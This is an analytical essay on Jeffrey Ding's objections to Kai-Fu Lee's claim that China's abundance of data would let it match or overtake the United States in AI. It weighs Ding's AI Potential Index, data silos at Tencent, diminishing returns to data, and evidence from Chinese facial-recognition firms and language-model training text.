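# Jeffrey Ding's objection to Kai-Fu Lee's claim that China is the "Saudi Arabia of data"

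## Kai-Fu Lee's case that data favours China

The investor Kai-Fu Lee called China "the Saudi Arabia of data" in *AI Superpowers*, his September 2018 book about artificial intelligence (AI) in China and the United States. He claimed that a country with more data than its rivals will have better AI. He thought that China had far more data, and that this would help it match or overtake the United States. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that China had more data but denied that this would decide the contest.

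Lee, a computer scientist by training, was born in Taiwan and went to school in Tennessee. He wrote a doctoral thesis on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, worked for Apple and Microsoft, and ran Google's business in China from 2005 to 2009. He then founded Sinovation Ventures, a fund that invests almost entirely in Chinese companies. So he knew the technology first-hand and had money in the firms whose success he was predicting. Ding, who studied China's AI policy, published *Deciphering China's AI Dream* in March 2018, six months before Lee's book, so the report answers earlier versions of the claim. His review essay on the book followed in November.

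### Why deep learning needs data

Nearly all the AI Lee had in mind uses one technique, deep learning. *The Four Waves of A.I.* (Lee, 2018), an essay adapted from the book, describes networks with up to billions of parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Engineers feed such a network labelled examples, such as past loans marked with whether the borrower repaid. The network produces a guess for each loan, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to bring the guesses closer to the labels. After enough examples, the network can make useful guesses about new applicants too.

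Deep networks need a lot of data because they have to learn which features matter. In older systems, people chose the relevant features, such as a borrower's income. With a deep network, engineers can put in all the data they have and leave the selection to training. *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of a talk Lee gave in January 2019, repeats one of the book's examples, that the battery level of a loan applicant's phone correlates slightly with repayment.

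A loan officer would never think of that signal, and a small lender wouldn't have enough data to detect it. The random error in a measured correlation is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases, so distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from chance takes about 40,000 loans. With 4,000, the random error would be larger than the correlation. Lee argues that deep learning beats experienced people by combining hundreds or thousands of signals this faint.

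Labels used to be expensive because people had to write them. Internet companies get them free, because a user's choice to click or not, or to buy or not, labels an example. That is why those companies were the first to profit from deep learning. Lee also said that each system works in only one domain, so one that has learned to judge loans cannot allocate assets.

### The argument step by step

Lee's first premise is that the big discovery in AI has already happened. He said sixty-two years of AI research had produced one real breakthrough, deep learning, about ten years before he spoke. He called the period after the breakthrough the age of implementation, when applying deep learning matters more than inventing new methods. He compared AI to electricity, where most of the work, once people understood it, lay in using it to light rooms, cook food and power trains.

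Lee argues that elite researchers matter less in the age of implementation. The algorithms are "pretty well known to many practitioners", he said in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, and a company mostly needs engineers who can fit them to a particular business. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he estimated that Americans outnumber Chinese ten to one among perhaps a thousand "super experts". He said China has more of the next hundred thousand experts, and a lot more of a million "mini-experts". These are round figures and he gave no source for them, but they illustrate his reasoning that the American lead is concentrated among the people least needed for implementation.

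Lee argued that once companies have enough computing power and engineering talent, the one with more data builds the better system, and that a company gains more from extra data than from hiring "three brilliant scientists". He was comparing a Chinese company with an American one of "equivalent skillset and funding", so he did not claim that data makes up for missing chips or bad engineers.

The last step in the argument is a loop in which more users produce more data, more data makes a better product, and a better product attracts more users. To show how data improves a product, Lee described a lender that has made a million loans with a default rate of 3 percent. It makes three million more, retrains its model, and the default rate falls "a tiny little bit". The example doesn't settle whether so small an improvement is enough to win a market. Lee used driverless trucks to illustrate the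 whole loop. If American unions delay road tests while China builds highways for the trucks, Chinese companies collect the driving data, improve their systems and eventually export them. A lead in data can therefore widen without further effort, while a lead in research shrinks as everyone learns the methods, so a country that starts behind could end up ahead.

Lee named two developments that would undermine his argument. The first is another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, which would probably put the United States back in the lead. He said that his premise of no such breakthrough "may very well be wrong". The second is a way to train AI with less data, which would "neutralise China's advantage", he told a conference in Singapore, according to Asia House, which held the event. These are large concessions, because Lee's forecast depends on a lull in invention and he did not estimate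 how long it would last, saying only that breakthroughs had been rare.

### From phone payments to Saudi Arabia

Before he put data first, Lee gave scientists the most weight. In *This is why China has the edge in Artificial Intelligence* (January 2017), he listed "massive data" as one of five building blocks of AI, along with data tagging, top scientists, well-defined industry needs and computing power, but wrote, "Most importantly, we need great scientists specialized in deep learning". He expected China to do well because of its researchers, its cash-rich traditional companies, its 800 million internet users and a market that foreigners found hard to enter.

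By December, Lee and Paul Triolo, of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, had published a white paper on Chinese AI. As Axios reported in *New paper*, they argued that a merely good researcher with "a ton of data" will outperform a brilliant one who has little. As evidence, they wrote that Chinese people paid by phone 50 times as much as Americans, ordered food by phone 10 times as much and used shared bicycles 300 times as much. They said of the resulting data, "This single advantage will be insurmountable by other countries." GZERO Media (2017), Eurasia Group's media arm, added that China had three times as many mobile phone users, but asked whether the advantage would be insurmountable.

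These ratios are proxies for the amount of data, not direct measurements of it. The most striking, the figure of 50, is weaker than it looks because it compares only phone payments in the two countries. It leaves out card payments, which Americans prefer and which also create records. Lee made nearly the same point in a different context in CBS News' *China's greatest natural resource may be its data*, when he remarked that the American government can already see Visa and MasterCard transactions.

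"Data is the new oil" was already a business slogan when Lee extended it to China in 2018. On 16 September, a little over a week before his book went on sale, he told a forum in China that if data were petroleum, China would be Saudi Arabia, as Gao and Wu reported in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (2018). The book makes the same comparison, in a sentence The Wire China quotes in a profile of Lee: "In the age of AI, where data is the new oil ..."

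Lee himself uses the shortened form, "the Saudi Arabia of data", elsewhere in the book, in a passage that the blog post *Lady, Where's My Spy Camera?* (2025) quotes. He used other versions on the book tour. NYU Tandon's *Megawatt AI Expert Kai-Fu Lee Draws Standing-Room Crowd* reports that he told engineering students on 9 October that China "is now to data what Saudi Arabia is to oil". In Singapore and at Stanford, he called China "the new OPEC", after the cartel of oil-exporting states.

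### More than a large population

Lee's slogan took in the kind of data Chinese companies hold as well as the country's 1.4 billion people. When IEEE Spectrum asked him whether Tencent, the Chinese internet company, really had more data than Google, he distinguished three measures: how many users a company has, how homogeneous they are, and how much it knows about each one. He said Tencent probably didn't have more users, because Google is international. But Google's users are spread across different countries, and its data from Estonia may be little help in India. As for how much a company knows about each person, Tencent's app WeChat took up half of the average Chinese user's time online and combined messaging with payments, taxis, food orders and much else.

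Comparisons of China's roughly 800 million internet users with America's 290 million count only each country's residents, but the large American companies gather data from most of the world. Lee's answer about Google therefore depends on Chinese data being more homogeneous. But if Estonian data is of little use in India, Chinese data may be of little use there either, which would limit Chinese companies' advantage abroad.

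Lee cared most about the depth of China's data. In the passage about the Saudi Arabia of data, he contrasts Silicon Valley's records of searches, photos and "likes" with Chinese companies' data on "the what, when, and where of physical purchases, meals, makeovers, and transportation". Payment, delivery and bicycle apps record what people do offline. Deep learning can only improve what it has data about, so Lee expected these records to make possible businesses that records of online activity could not.

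Lee loosely combined breadth and depth into a single estimate, that China has about ten times as much data as the United States. At the Council on Foreign Relations he multiplied three to four times the users by three to four times the depth, which gives 9 to 16. In a television interview that Zeringue (2018) excerpts in *Kai-Fu Lee*, he multiplied four times the people by "maybe two or three times" the data from each, which gives 8 to 12. The second calculation gives 5.5 to 8 if population is replaced with the user counts from his New York lecture. These inputs justify little more precision than "several times as much".

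Lee argued that Chinese attitudes to privacy made data easy to collect. In *Why China will win the global race for complete AI dominance*, an interview on the website of his firm, Sinovation Ventures, he said people in China would give up personal data in return for "convenience or safety". He put it more carefully in New York the following January, saying that Chinese consumers were starting to ask for privacy and that selling personal data was already a crime, but that concern about privacy remained much greater in the United States.

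### Forecasts for four kinds of AI

Lee divided AI applications into four waves, and his forecasts varied considerably from wave to wave. He discussed the waves in *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, a McKinsey Global Institute interview from the months before the book.

Internet AI, which chooses advertisements, news and products from users' clicks, was an American strength, but Chinese companies with more data were catching up. Perception AI uses cameras, microphones and other sensors, for instance to recognise a returning customer or count pupils in a classroom. Lee expected China to lead there because its citizens would accept the cameras more readily. He called autonomous AI, meaning robots and driverless vehicles, "50-50" because the United States had clearly better technology, but China had policies that would put vehicles on the road and start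 collecting data sooner.

Lee made an exception for business AI, which works on the records of banks, insurers, hospitals and similar institutions. He gave the United States a substantial lead there, "probably for five years or longer". He said easier access to data might put some Chinese companies ahead in certain fields, such as healthcare. In most others, Chinese data was not yet fully digitised, structured or stored in a form that a company could use, whereas American firms had kept orderly records for longer. Lee and Woetzel (2018) had noted the same lag in January. In *China has transformed into a digital giant*, they wrote that China led in digitising consumer industries but that its businesses trailed.

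This concession narrows the claim quite a bit. Chinese banks and hospitals serve an enormous population and generate a huge number of events, but Lee judged that this did not put China ahead, because the events had not become usable records. He made much the same point to CBS News about traffic on China's state-managed telecom networks, calling it "too large and too raw to be useful for artificial intelligence". His forecasts follow the supply of well-organised data in each field rather than the national total that the slogan refers to. Even so, in September 2018 he made the bold overall prediction that China would be on an equal footing with the United States in AI technology within five years.

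### What the comparison with oil implies

Oil gives a country power for reasons that may not apply to data. A few countries hold most of the oil, and the rest must buy it. Oil is also interchangeable, since a refinery can turn crude from different fields into fuel for trucks, ships or power stations. And the state that controls the wells can raise the price or withhold supplies, as Arab producers did in 1973. Taken literally, Lee's comparison implies that rivals cannot get enough data elsewhere, that China's data will suit whatever AI task turns out to matter, and that the country as a whole can use this data even though separate companies hold it.

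Lee may not have meant all of that. Often he used the comparison only to say that AI runs on data as an engine runs on fuel. But the conclusion that a larger stock of data will carry a whole country past its rival depends on all three implications, and on ten times the data making a system much better. Someone who grants that China has the larger stock can still reject the conclusion by denying any one of these. Interchangeability looks like the weakest of the three implications because, by Lee's own account of deep learning, a system trained on loans can't even allocate assets, so takeaway orders, however many, won't teach one to read an MRI scan.

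## Ding's objection and how it developed

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Ding accepted that China led in data but argued that it trailed the United States in everything else AI depends on. His main objection to the oil comparison eventually became that data, unlike oil, isn't interchangeable.

### A "closed critical mass" of data

Ding treated data as one of four drivers of AI development, alongside hardware, research and commercial activity. He called China's data a "closed critical mass". To show its size, he cited Bai Chunli, president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who expected China to hold 20 percent of the world's data by 2020, and a consulting firm that projected 30 percent by 2030. He also wrote that Chinese companies and government agencies commonly shared data, which is hard to reconcile with what he later wrote about Tencent.

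Ding used "closed" to mean that China kept its data at home and its internet separate from the rest of the world's. A 2017 cybersecurity law barred foreign firms from storing data on Chinese customers abroad, and the government had blocked Facebook and Google, which helped WeChat and the microblogging service Weibo grow. Ding thought this could help or hurt China. If data is scarce, China has a resource that only its own companies and institutes can use. But if companies elsewhere pool their data across borders, China misses out on the benefits. Unlike an oil state that hurts its customers when it stops exporting, a country that hoards data may mostly hurt its own companies, which lose the chance to combine it with data from elsewhere.

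Ding also doubted that weak privacy rules would keep helping Chinese companies. In January 2018 the government had released a personal information standard that Samm Sacks, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judged more onerous than the European Union's data protection law. The standard was two months old when Ding published, so he couldn't know how strictly anyone would apply it. He also quoted researchers at Tencent and a government-affiliated institute who wanted looser rules. They called access to data a "pain point" for Chinese AI and warned that many applications would be "water without a source" unless the government adopted a policy of opening up data.

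### How much data would have to count

Ding combined the four drivers into the AI Potential Index (AIPI), his estimate of each country's share of the world's AI capability. Nobody can measure capability directly, so he used proxies. He took each country's share of the world total for each proxy, averaged the shares within each driver, and then averaged the four drivers with equal weight.

| Driver | What Ding counted | China (%) | United States (%) |
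|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one kind of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile users | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial activity | AI companies; investment in them; funding for start-ups in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |

China's score is (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9)/4 = 17, and America's is (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1)/4 = 33, so on this index China had about half of America's capability.

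Anyone who puts data first will reject the equal weights. Ding's example was Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, who called data the "primary means of production" and thought China's lead in it would outweigh its deficits elsewhere. To test this, Ding multiplied each country's data score by a number x, divided its other three scores by x, and looked for the x that would make the two countries equal:

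20x + 48.5/x = 5.5x + 124.6/x

China leads by 14.5 points in data and trails by 76.1 points in the other three drivers combined. Its lead would offset that deficit if data had about 5.2 times the weight of each other driver (76.1 divided by 14.5), which is equivalent to multiplying data's weight by 2.29 and dividing the others by 2.29. Ding wrote "over four times", which is correct but imprecise.

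Ding worked out that Lu would have to defend a weight of 5.2. This is useful but doesn't refute Lu, because Ding did not show that the weight is too high. He cited a survey in which AI experts disagreed widely about how much each input contributes to progress. A weighted average is also a poor model of Lee's view that data becomes decisive past a threshold of computing power and talent, because no fixed set of weights can represent a threshold.

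The figure for data is the least reliable in the table. Ding wanted each country's share of the world's data, but he found no figure for the United States and used mobile users instead. He listed 416.7 million of them in America, more than the country has people, so he was counting subscriptions. A subscription counts the same whether its owner pays for lunch with the phone or only makes calls, so the index misses the depth of Chinese data, which Lee cared about most. Ding knew the measure was crude. In a note to the table he mentioned Lee and Triolo's 50-to-1 ratio for phone payments, and he also suggested refinements, such as the quality of the data, how well its different holders could integrate it, and how much of it multinational companies gathered abroad, but he included none of these in the score.

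The weight data needs for China to draw level with America depends heavily on the proxy for data, ranging from about five times that of each other driver down to no extra weight. Ding did not do the following calculation, but his table allows it. With equal weights, China draws level if its share of the world's data is 76 percentage points higher than America's. If phone payments, in which China led America 50 to 1, are the proxy, China reaches that gap once it holds about 78 percent of the world total and America 1.6 percent. China might conceivably have had that share of phone payments in 2017, but it can't have had that share of all data if Bai's 20 percent was anywhere near right.

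Lee's estimate that China has ten times as much data as the United States barely changes the index, because it only lowers an American share that was already small. If China has 20 percent of the world's data and America 2 percent, China's lead is 18 points, and data must still weigh 4.2 times as much as each other driver.

### What a data set is good for

In November 2018, Ding reviewed Lee's book in *Foreign Affairs* with fellow researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner. By then his argument had moved from how much data China had to what anyone could do with it. The review, *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, calls China's larger quantity of data "indisputable", since China has more internet users than the United States and Europe combined. It treats how important data is and how well Chinese companies can use theirs as open questions.

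They cite Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain research group and then worked at Baidu, on the importance of data. Ng argued that "big data is overhyped" because many problems don't produce data sets big enough to train on. His point doesn't undercut Lee's argument for online shopping or lending, which produce millions of examples, but it does mean that China's large population hardly helps with a problem like spotting a rare fault in one factory's product.

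The reviewers also dispute Lee's premise that the big discovery in AI had already happened, arguing that researchers laid the foundations of deep learning decades ago and have kept improving it through small and medium-sized innovations. If the methods are still changing, laboratories that do fundamental research can keep pulling ahead, and Lee conceded that America was stronger there. This is a good reply to Lee's history, but it doesn't quite establish an American advantage. Ding had written in March that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world. If so, published improvements might reach Chinese laboratories about as fast as American ones.

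Their objection to the oil comparison is stronger. They write that the usefulness of a data set is "mostly limited to questions relating to that specific data set". They accept that foreign companies would struggle to match Chinese ones at predicting which news stories Chinese readers want, or at recognising faces in street surveillance footage. But they see no clear reason why those leads should help China in areas policymakers often talk about, such as the military balance of power.

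Lee could hardly disagree with the general point, since he has said himself that each AI system works in only one domain. He could answer that he was writing about commercial products, where many narrow leads may together be worth a lot of money. Zwetsloot and colleagues partly anticipate this answer when they suggest that his focus on products may explain why he says nothing about geopolitics. But his book also forecasts a change in the order of the "AI superpowers", and to support that forecast he needs to explain how a lead in food delivery would produce a lead in other domains.

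### Tencent's departments

The reviewers' doubt about whether Chinese companies can use their data rests on evidence from one company, Tencent. Ding gave the details in an April 2019 article for the technology site TechNode, adapted from ChinAI, his weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. In it, he describes an essay by Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, who had interviewed Tencent insiders. Li wrote that the company's customer data was scattered among departments and had become their "private property". For example, the department that ran WeChat's advertising algorithms was separate from the WeChat department and had no access to its data. As a result, Li wrote, Tencent's algorithms "still give a very imprecise profile of users". He also wrote that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on algorithms.

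These are data silos, stores of data that one department holds and others can't use. Li relied on anonymous insiders, but Tencent's executives admitted much the same in public. The South China Morning Post's *Tencent seeks to kill silo culture that gave it WeChat*, from the same week as the review, reports that at an internal meeting the president of the company's new cloud group said it had "difficulties achieving cooperation and collaboration". Tony Zhang Zhidong, a Tencent co-founder, had said in September that fragmented teams caused waste and friction in data and AI research. The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, a rival of Tencent, but Tencent had published Zhang's remarks on its own WeChat account.

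The silos came from a practice that had served Tencent well. Managers set several teams to compete on the same task, which they called horse racing. WeChat began that way in 2010, when a team of fewer than ten people built the first version in just over two months and beat two others. But competing teams have little reason to share what they know, so the practice works much less well for training a system on everything the company has learned about its users than for inventing a messaging app.

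The Tencent case is well-chosen evidence against Lee, because he used WeChat himself as an example of how much a Chinese company knows about each person. If WeChat's data didn't reach the people responsible for its advertising algorithms, the amount of data a country holds overstates what its companies can train on. But the case is much less useful for comparing China with America. That would require a similar look inside Alibaba and Baidu, and inside Google and Facebook, where departments may guard their data too. Ding has criticized other people's work for the same fault, telling Fortune (2019) that much writing on Chinese AI seems to come from a "vacuum", with little comparison to other countries.

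A company can also break up its silos by reorganising, but that won't make payment records useful for driving a car. Tencent announced a restructuring in September 2018 and set up a committee to build a shared technology platform. The head of its cloud group expected the change to take three to five years. Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025) reports that the company was still reorganising in December 2025, when it created an AI Data Department and a Data Computing Platform Department. The new departments show that Tencent still thought its arrangements for data needed work, but they don't prove that the old silos had survived.

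### Simulated miles and smaller batches

Ding made the point about data sets more sharply as his newsletter neared its third anniversary. "Data is always application-specific", he said in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. He added that having the most mobile phone users doesn't help with autonomous vehicles. This is a fair objection to both Lee's slogan and Ding's own index, which had used mobile users to measure data for AI in general.

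Ding gave an example from manufacturing, which he called "unsexy AI". A system that inspects knives on a production line has to learn what a flawed blade looks like. According to an article he had translated, leading Chinese companies had defect rates of about 1 percent, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 percent for similar products in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland. Better inspection could be worth a good deal to China, but the data for it has to come from factories, and phone payment data would not help.

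Ding also argued that AI was coming to need less real data, a possibility he had raised in his 2018 report, crediting it to Toner. He believed that Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, had driven more simulated miles than real ones in the previous year. If engineers can simulate driving, Lee's Chinese trucks gain less from getting onto the highway first. They still gain something, because a simulator's accuracy depends on its makers' knowledge of real roads. Comparing the number of simulated and real miles also doesn't show how much each kind improved the cars' driving.

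Ding added that in some settings developers could now train on less data and get the same performance. Lee had named this as one of the two developments that would undo his own argument. Ding was speaking generally and offered no measurements of how far the trend had gone.

On privacy, Ding described surveys of thousands of Chinese adults in which a very large majority opposed the sharing of facial data. He specified that this concerned abuse by companies rather than by the government. He also noted that Huawei and the online retailer JD.com had invested in federated learning, a technique in which several parties train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Ding took this as a sign that privacy had begun to constrain Chinese companies. The technique may also help them, since it is one way to learn from data held in different silos.

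### Whether China is good at applying AI

Most of these objections concern data. In his later work, Ding challenged a different part of Lee's case, the expectation that China would do well in an age of implementation. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, an essay that followed his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he distinguishes a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread a technology through its economy, which he calls diffusion. He thinks diffusion matters more than innovation for general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every industry. He argues that in the decades before 1914, America overtook its rivals mainly by adapting machine tools to nearly every branch of industry, and that its inventions in electricity and chemicals mattered less.

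Lee would agree with much of this. Both men compare AI to electricity and expect the gains to come from putting it to use. Ding had also moved somewhat closer to Lee's position since 2018, when he and his fellow reviewers had argued from America's strength in fundamental research. He now granted that some Chinese models beat their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks, and he criticised other analysts for being preoccupied with breakthroughs. But he disputed that China was good at implementation.

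His evidence comes largely from older technologies. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. According to a 2020 report, fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized enterprises had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations. Ding also cited a shortage of AI workers, which the Chinese government put at 5 million. According to a white paper he cited, many universities lacked the computing power and data to give students practice.

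Several of these figures were old when Ding used them, and ranking countries by average access favors small, rich ones over a very large one like China. But the figures fit Lee's own admission that China was behind in business AI. A factory without sensors or software produces no data for a neural network to learn from, so slow adoption of older technology also limits the supply of data. Ding conceded that China had succeeded on a large scale with consumer applications such as mobile payments, the source of most of Lee's examples, so he and Lee were largely describing different parts of the Chinese economy.

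Ding's evidence on recent AI is thinner. He cited a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, which found that many industrial companies did not really use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, because the models performed poorly on specific industrial tasks and were expensive to adapt. This lends some support to his view that data is application-specific, even for systems that learn from text on every subject. He also pointed to draft rules of April 2023 that required developers to verify the truth of their training data, which is hard to do for a vast collection of internet text. The government later relaxed some of these rules.

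Ding accepted that the gap was not unique to China. In a 2024 survey of six countries, only 7 percent of Americans and 1 percent of Japanese said they used ChatGPT every day. The survey did not cover China, and Ding gave no comparable figure for it, so his essay shows more clearly that China lags in cloud computing and factory software than that it lags in AI itself. The Chinese government has since made adoption an explicit goal. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, predicts that the government will miss its 2030 target.

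## Evidence on whether China's data produces better AI

Nobody has tested Lee's claim directly by giving similar companies very different amounts of data and comparing what they build. One study of Chinese facial-recognition companies comes fairly close. The other evidence is expert judgement, some rough counts, and the performance of the AI systems each country has produced since Lee wrote.

### How much usable data China has

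Matt Sheehan, an analyst at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, compared data to labour. A country can have plenty of workers and still get little from them if they lack skills or can't move to where the jobs are. In *Much Ado About Data* (2019), he split data into five dimensions and judged which country led on each.

| Dimension | What it covers | Leader in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of users | Tie |
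| Depth | How much of each user's behaviour companies record | China |
| Quality | Accuracy, and storage in a form computers can read | United States |
| Diversity | Variety of languages, ethnicities and nationalities | United States |
| Access | Data from streets and other public places | China |

The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* reports that Sheehan scored data quantity as a tie. WeChat had 1.1 billion users, almost all of them Chinese, while Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide. Sheehan conceded less to Lee than Ding did, since Ding had accepted that China led in quantity.

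The comparison favours Lee on the depth of data because, as he pointed out, Chinese apps also record what people do offline. Having more kinds of data about each person should help Chinese companies predict what Chinese customers will do.

Diverse data matters more once a company sells abroad. Sheehan expected that a system trained on a billion Chinese faces would be excellent at recognising another Chinese face but might do poorly on faces in Ethiopia or Norway. Google and Facebook already had users in most of the places where they might want to sell. But Chinese companies had detailed records of both rich Shanghai residents and poor farmers in Guizhou, and Sheehan thought that what they learned from the farmers might apply in parts of Indonesia or India.

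China's lead in access came mainly from surveillance and traffic cameras, but many had no AI, and others couldn't store their data properly or feed it into larger systems. Sheehan called his ratings "relatively subjective" and asked readers to suggest ways of measuring each dimension. He also didn't weight the dimensions, so the countries weren't necessarily even overall, though each led in two and they tied in one.

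The economist Preston McAfee, in *Review of AI Superpowers*, doubted that phone payments gave China much of a lead even in depth. He wrote that Visa's transactions were similar in scale to those of WeChat Pay, and that most of China's payment data was locked up in WeChat Pay and its rival Alipay. He also argued that if China's market is so unusual that only local companies can prosper there, as Lee claimed, data about it is probably of little use elsewhere.

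### Whether more data keeps helping

McAfee, who had worked at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, accepted Lee's rule that good algorithms with more data beat better algorithms with less, but only for some applications. People keep searching the web for new things, such as a hit song, and the company with more searches learns first what they want. He thought a shortage of data was less likely to hold back systems that classify photographs or solve customers' problems.

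Data also ages at very different rates. McAfee wrote that a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge tagged fifty years ago is nearly as useful as one tagged today, while news data loses half its value in less than a day. If data loses exactly half its value each day, an archive of any length is worth at most two days of fresh data, because yesterday's data counts half as much as today's, the day before's a quarter, and so on. Nobody can stockpile such data like oil. But a company with ten times as many readers has ten times as much useful data every day, so rapid ageing makes Lee's point about users more important and his point about accumulated records less so.

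Data also has diminishing returns, meaning that each additional batch tends to improve a model less than the one before. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, and that it gets 10 percent of cases wrong with 10,000 examples. It will get 3.2 percent wrong with 100,000, 1 percent with a million and 0.3 percent with ten million. A company with ten times its rival's data will have an error rate 6.8 percentage points lower if the rival has 10,000 examples, but only 0.7 points lower if the rival has a million.

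Real returns are often worse than that because some errors are unavoidable. Suppose illnesses and job losses that no data would have predicted account for 2.8 points of the 3 percent default rate at Lee's lender. Going from one million loans to four million halves the remaining 0.2 points, so the default rate falls only to 2.9 percent.

Diminishing returns weaken Lee's argument most in the businesses he liked best, where large Chinese and American companies already have millions of examples. A small improvement can still be valuable, since raising accuracy by 0.7 percentage points over a billion payments would prevent about 7 million mistakes. Returns also diminish more slowly for rare events. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles of driving, a company with data from 10 million miles has about ten examples, and one with data from 100 million has about a hundred. Lee's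 feedback loop is therefore more plausible for driverless trucks than for takeaway orders, unless engineers can simulate the rare events.

McAfee had another explanation for the success of the delivery and taxi apps that Lee admired. Buyers and sellers attract each other, so the company that creates a market is hard to displace. It would have this advantage even if it kept no data, so the growth of these apps is weak evidence that data gave them better AI.

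### From police cameras to shops

Ding's claim that data is application-specific is easier to test, because researchers can find companies that got data for one purpose and see what else they made. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) did this for facial recognition in China. It matched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 companies that made facial-recognition software. Police forces and other public security agencies had hired several hundred of these companies, which could then train their systems on surveillance video.

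A police contract brings a company money, reputation and connections as well as data. To isolate the effect of the data, the economists compared companies that had won data-rich police contracts with companies that had won data-scarce ones. They called a contract data-rich if the surrounding prefecture had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They counted the software each company registered with the government before and after its first contract.

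Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, an increase of 20.2 percent over the pre-contract level. The statistical range for that estimate is about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Software for government customers rose by 2.9 products, or 51.9 percent. By the same estimates, companies with data-scarce contracts added about 5.8 commercial products, so the richer data accounts for roughly a quarter of the data-rich group's growth.

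The companies that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, which might have helped them even without the data. But the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts, and the result held when the economists allowed for differences in the companies' earlier productivity. The evidence is weaker on quality, because the economists mostly counted products, which is a poor measure of how accurate the software was. The neural network they used to sort products by type of customer had a median accuracy of only 72 percent, though stricter sorting didn't change the result.

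Yang explains in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that a company can use one algorithm for both kinds of customer. Software that follows a suspect from camera to camera can also follow a shopper around a store. This is good evidence for Lee, and it goes further than Ding's side had granted. The 2018 review conceded only that Chinese companies would be hard to match at street surveillance itself. Still, the companies reused the data for nearly the same task. The study doesn't show that pictures of faces help with loans or translation, and it includes no American companies.

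The economists also used the number of cameras nearby to infer how much data a company received, which may be unreliable. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) read procurement contracts and regulations and found tight controls on what companies may do with government data. Companies often developed products with public data, synthetic data or their own data instead.

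Cheng and Lim did not try to measure this effect, and the two papers may be compatible. Beraja and colleagues count a trained algorithm as a way of sharing data, so a company could still produce the extra software under a contract that forbids it to copy police video but lets it keep an algorithm trained on that video. Whether contracts usually allow this matters a good deal for Lee's case.

The evidence on military uses favours Ding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed Lee's Saudi Arabia comparison in *Messier than Oil* and concluded that China's commercial data was unlikely to give it an advantage in military operations. Military systems need data from the environment where they will operate. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the CSET report, gives the example of a self-driving tank on shell-pocked ground, which civilian traffic data would not help. CSET thought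 the advantage in any application would go to whichever country first had the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training.

The Economist saw China's real advantage in data labelling, according to *China's advantage in AI is more subtle*, a note on the law firm Reed Smith's website. China had enough cheap labour to label data efficiently. This saves Chinese companies money, but it gives them little that rivals can't buy. Megvii, a facial-recognition company that Lee's fund had backed, spent over $30 million on labelled data in three years, or about $10 million a year. A large American company could easily afford that, and it could also hire labellers in other low-wage countries.

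The Chinese government has since organised labelling on a large scale. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reports that seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 people in this work. The datasets totalled 1,565 petabytes at the end of June, up more than 60 percent in three months. These are the National Data Administration's own figures. Petabytes are also another crude proxy, because video takes up far more space than text even when it contains little useful information.

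### Language models and the Chinese web

Lee wrote before large language models came to dominate AI, and these models need a different kind of data. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a text, so nobody has to label the text by hand, and much of it comes from the public web. Records of people's daily activities, such as what they ate for lunch, are of little use for this training.

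The public web contains much less Chinese than English. Table.Media's *AI* (2024) put Chinese at 5.2 percent of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on, and English at 43.2 percent. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) gives 1.3 percent for Chinese and nearly half for English, but those figures come from W3Techs, which counts websites regardless of how many pages they have. Common Crawl is the better guide to the supply of training text, and it contains about eight times as much English as Chinese.

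Chinese people write plenty online, but much of it is inside apps. The Next Web reports that WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share their data with outside developers. Data is therefore siloed between companies too. In June 2026 the government announced a plan for national training datasets by 2028, in fields from farming to finance. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, describes Chinese-language data as a "more winnable" arena for China while America restricts China's access to technology.

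Censorship further reduces the text available for training. In *Stephen Roach thinks China is poorly positioned to capitalise on recent advances* (2023), Roach, the former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, argued that Lee had overlooked language models and that censorship would leave China with "small language models", because developers couldn't train on discussions that censors had removed, such as those of the Cultural Revolution or the Tiananmen Square killings. Roach said he couldn't quantify the effect, but as a rough guide he cited the pressure group Freedom House, which gave China 2 points out of 35 for freedom of online content, against an average of 20 across the 70 countries it surveyed.

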